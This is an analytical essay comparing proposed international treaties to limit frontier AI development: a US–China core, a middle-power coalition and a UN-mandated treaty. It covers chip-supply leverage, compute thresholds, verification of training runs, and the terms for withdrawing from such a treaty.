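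No government has used this leverage against the United States, where it would be weaker. American companies design most of the chips and supply essential parts and software to the foreign factories, and one American company, Micron, makes memory. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands all depend on the United States for defense, and Washington persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports to China in 2023. The Netherlands has since joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group.

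A cutoff would still affect American developers fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the latest twelve months provide about 60 percent of the computing power of all AI chips sold so far. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a cutoff would slow the growth of their systems without stopping their work.

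A coalition could also use access to its markets as leverage. The EU already applies the AI Act to American companies that sell there, and a coalition could go further by requiring any company that sells to its members to follow the same limits on every model it trains. This would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, since by Epoch AI's count China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. It would do little to limit a military project or a company that kept its best model for internal use.

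### Proposals for a treaty

| | US–China core | Middle-power coalition | UN-mandated treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | The two leading powers | Countries with less frontier AI | A General Assembly majority |
| **Who can stop it at the outset** | Either of the two | No single state | No single state |
| **Pressure on outsiders** | Denial of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Chip supplies and access to markets | Any trade clauses that members accept |

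#### A core of two

The most detailed text is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. They want to stop its development, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's AI.

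The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring of runs above 10²². Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that amount. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the banned level.

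The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could amend the treaty by consensus, while other parties could only recommend changes. Scher and colleagues say this reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities". The arrangement resembles the 1963 test ban, whose three original parties kept a veto over amendments. Like the test ban, the treaty would require the most from the states that wrote it.

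Non-parties would face a penalty of the kind Barrett describes. Under Article I, only parties could own AI chips above a low limit or the equipment to make them. Under Article XII, if sanctions and other measures failed, a party could sabotage or bomb facilities in any country, including a non-party, that was developing superintelligence. The draft bases this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and building a data center is not one. A treaty also cannot take away a third state's rights without its consent. And a state that joined because others had threatened to bomb it could argue that Article 52 of the Vienna Convention made its consent void.

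The threat of force would also be least believable against the two countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons. Each would comply because of how the other would respond, as in the two-leader example. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by both could attract nearly every other state or suppress development elsewhere. That is plausible, since the two have about four-fifths of the chips and great influence over the suppliers. But Scher and colleagues also write that neither government is worried enough to agree. They suggest beginning with joint declarations, secure communication channels and confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is a step in that direction, though its purpose is far more modest.

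#### Middle powers

In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed an agreement among middle powers, designed to begin without the United States or China and to put growing pressure on both as it gained members. The members would accept limits on their own AI research first.

They would give up little frontier AI by doing so. *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* estimates that Britain will have the third-largest capacity in 2030, with 1.4 gigawatts compared with 35.3 for the United States. The coalition's success would depend almost entirely on the pressure it could apply. For that it would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and preferably Taiwan, and each would be risking a major industry and its American security guarantee. Each would also be tempted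 to let the others take these risks, so Barrett's problem would recur within the coalition.

These countries could use their position to seek measures short of a ban. Supplier governments could require chipmakers to record where every advanced chip goes, or make sales conditional on notice of large training runs. The American government would find such conditions easier to tolerate than a cutoff, and the records would help with any later treaty. A middle-power group could also prepare definitions and inspection methods for such a treaty, much as the IAEA's guidelines helped negotiators finish two conventions quickly after Chernobyl.

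#### A treaty with a UN mandate

The General Assembly could vote to call a treaty conference, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the Assembly's annual high-level meetings. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits for the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. The Assembly has not opened negotiations, and neither leading power currently supports binding limits there.

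A UN treaty would give every country a voice, including countries that have no AI industry but could be harmed by an AI accident. But most members would have little AI development to restrain, so a large number of ratifications would be little evidence that the treaty limited frontier AI. The treaty could take effect quickly unless its drafters required American and Chinese ratification first. But it would need a trade clause to influence either country, and the developing countries that came to Geneva in July asking for access to AI would have good reason to vote against restricting trade in chips.

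### The case that a treaty is unnecessary

Aaron Scher, who helped write the superintelligence draft, has also described conditions under which governments would not need a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States could control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while, if it kept its lead, strictly controlled chip exports, and had security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the trained models. The US government currently also favors national rules, but for a different reason, which is that it thinks each country should write its own.

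The main difficulty is that the American lead is short. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Seven times as much computing power has evidently not produced a long lead in models. Tighter controls might lengthen it, and Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei give that idea some support. But a lead makes the world safer only if the government that has it uses it to regulate, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licenses.

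The argument for doing without a treaty is stronger against some proposals than others. Against a US–China core, its strength depends on whether the lead can grow faster than the danger. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years would consider a seven-month lead too short and an agreement with China the only way to slow down without falling behind. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible would think the draft gave up a great advantage for nothing. Scher and colleagues rely on surveys in which many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. These figures are opinions, and a cautious government could accept them as a reason to prepare inspections without accepting a ban lasting decades.

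The argument for relying on an American lead is less useful to middle powers, because they have no control over American companies and would have to trust Washington to regulate them. Their strongest alternative may be a bilateral deal that gives them access to American models in return for cooperation on chips, and many are already choosing this. The argument is strong against a UN treaty that sets limits it cannot enforce, but much weaker against one that only requires states to report serious accidents. A reporting requirement would place little burden on the United States and would not weaken its lead.

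Some opponents would rely on defenses instead, such as more secure software or better protection against engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues answer that attackers may get a new capability before defenders adapt to it. That is probably true of some dangers. But stronger defenses would help with or without a treaty, and no outsider could free ride on them as it could on another country's restraint.

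### Checking compliance

Barrett's model assumes that everyone can see which countries are restraining themselves. Governments could detect a chemical factory or a nuclear test from a distance far more easily than they could tell what a data center was computing. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because developers could spread a training run over many sites and hide smaller data centers. Inspectors could begin now by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips whose location can be verified remotely would be less intrusive, but they need better protection against tampering.

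Verification requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Data centers could keep records of their work, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted, though no such facility exists. Another method is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that they could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think that verification is feasible if governments want it enough to grant physical access, but that most of the methods they examined need years of further research.

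Chips that have already escaped the controls leave a serious gap. If one percent of the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents ran together at full speed, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in under two days. Real training is slower, but not by enough to matter. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. According to the draft, the number of calculations needed to reach the same capability falls to about a third each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, with inspectors interviewing scientists and tracking their employment. Democracies would find that hard to accept, and no government could be confident that it had found every small team.

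A consensus rule could also undermine inspection, because the draft requires the Executive Council's consensus for a surprise visit to a suspicious site. Unless the suspected state loses its vote, the United States and China could each block an inspection of themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the United States and China would still use their own intelligence services, which might matter more to them than the council.

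A middle-power coalition or a UN body could not inspect American or Chinese data centers without permission. It could still gather sales records from chip suppliers, satellite images of construction and reports from whistleblowers. That evidence might be enough to estimate each country's computing power, but not to show whether a company had broken a training limit.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that expects AI to change quickly will want to know how it could get out of an agreement. Finke studied eight earlier agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none defined when its purpose would be complete. For AI, Finke suggests a fixed-term limit, during which a new organization works out what would make it safe to raise the limit. If members instead waited for experts to agree that AI had become safe, they could argue for years about whether that had happened,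 and companies would have a strong interest in the answer.

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so a member could leave before the outsider caught up. Finke thinks a rapidly advancing outsider could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention, which might give members another way out. Ukraine invoked this rule to suspend the mine ban.

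Scher and colleagues want leaving to be much harder. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would then still face the draft's penalties for outsiders, including force. Like Barrett's penalty, these terms would prevent any member from gaining by leaving. But the United States and China would have to risk their AI industries on a treaty that neither could abandon safely, and both would probably insist on a notice period closer to four months. With that shorter notice, each would have to plan for the other's departure from the day it joined, and would have a reason to keep its chips and engineers ready.
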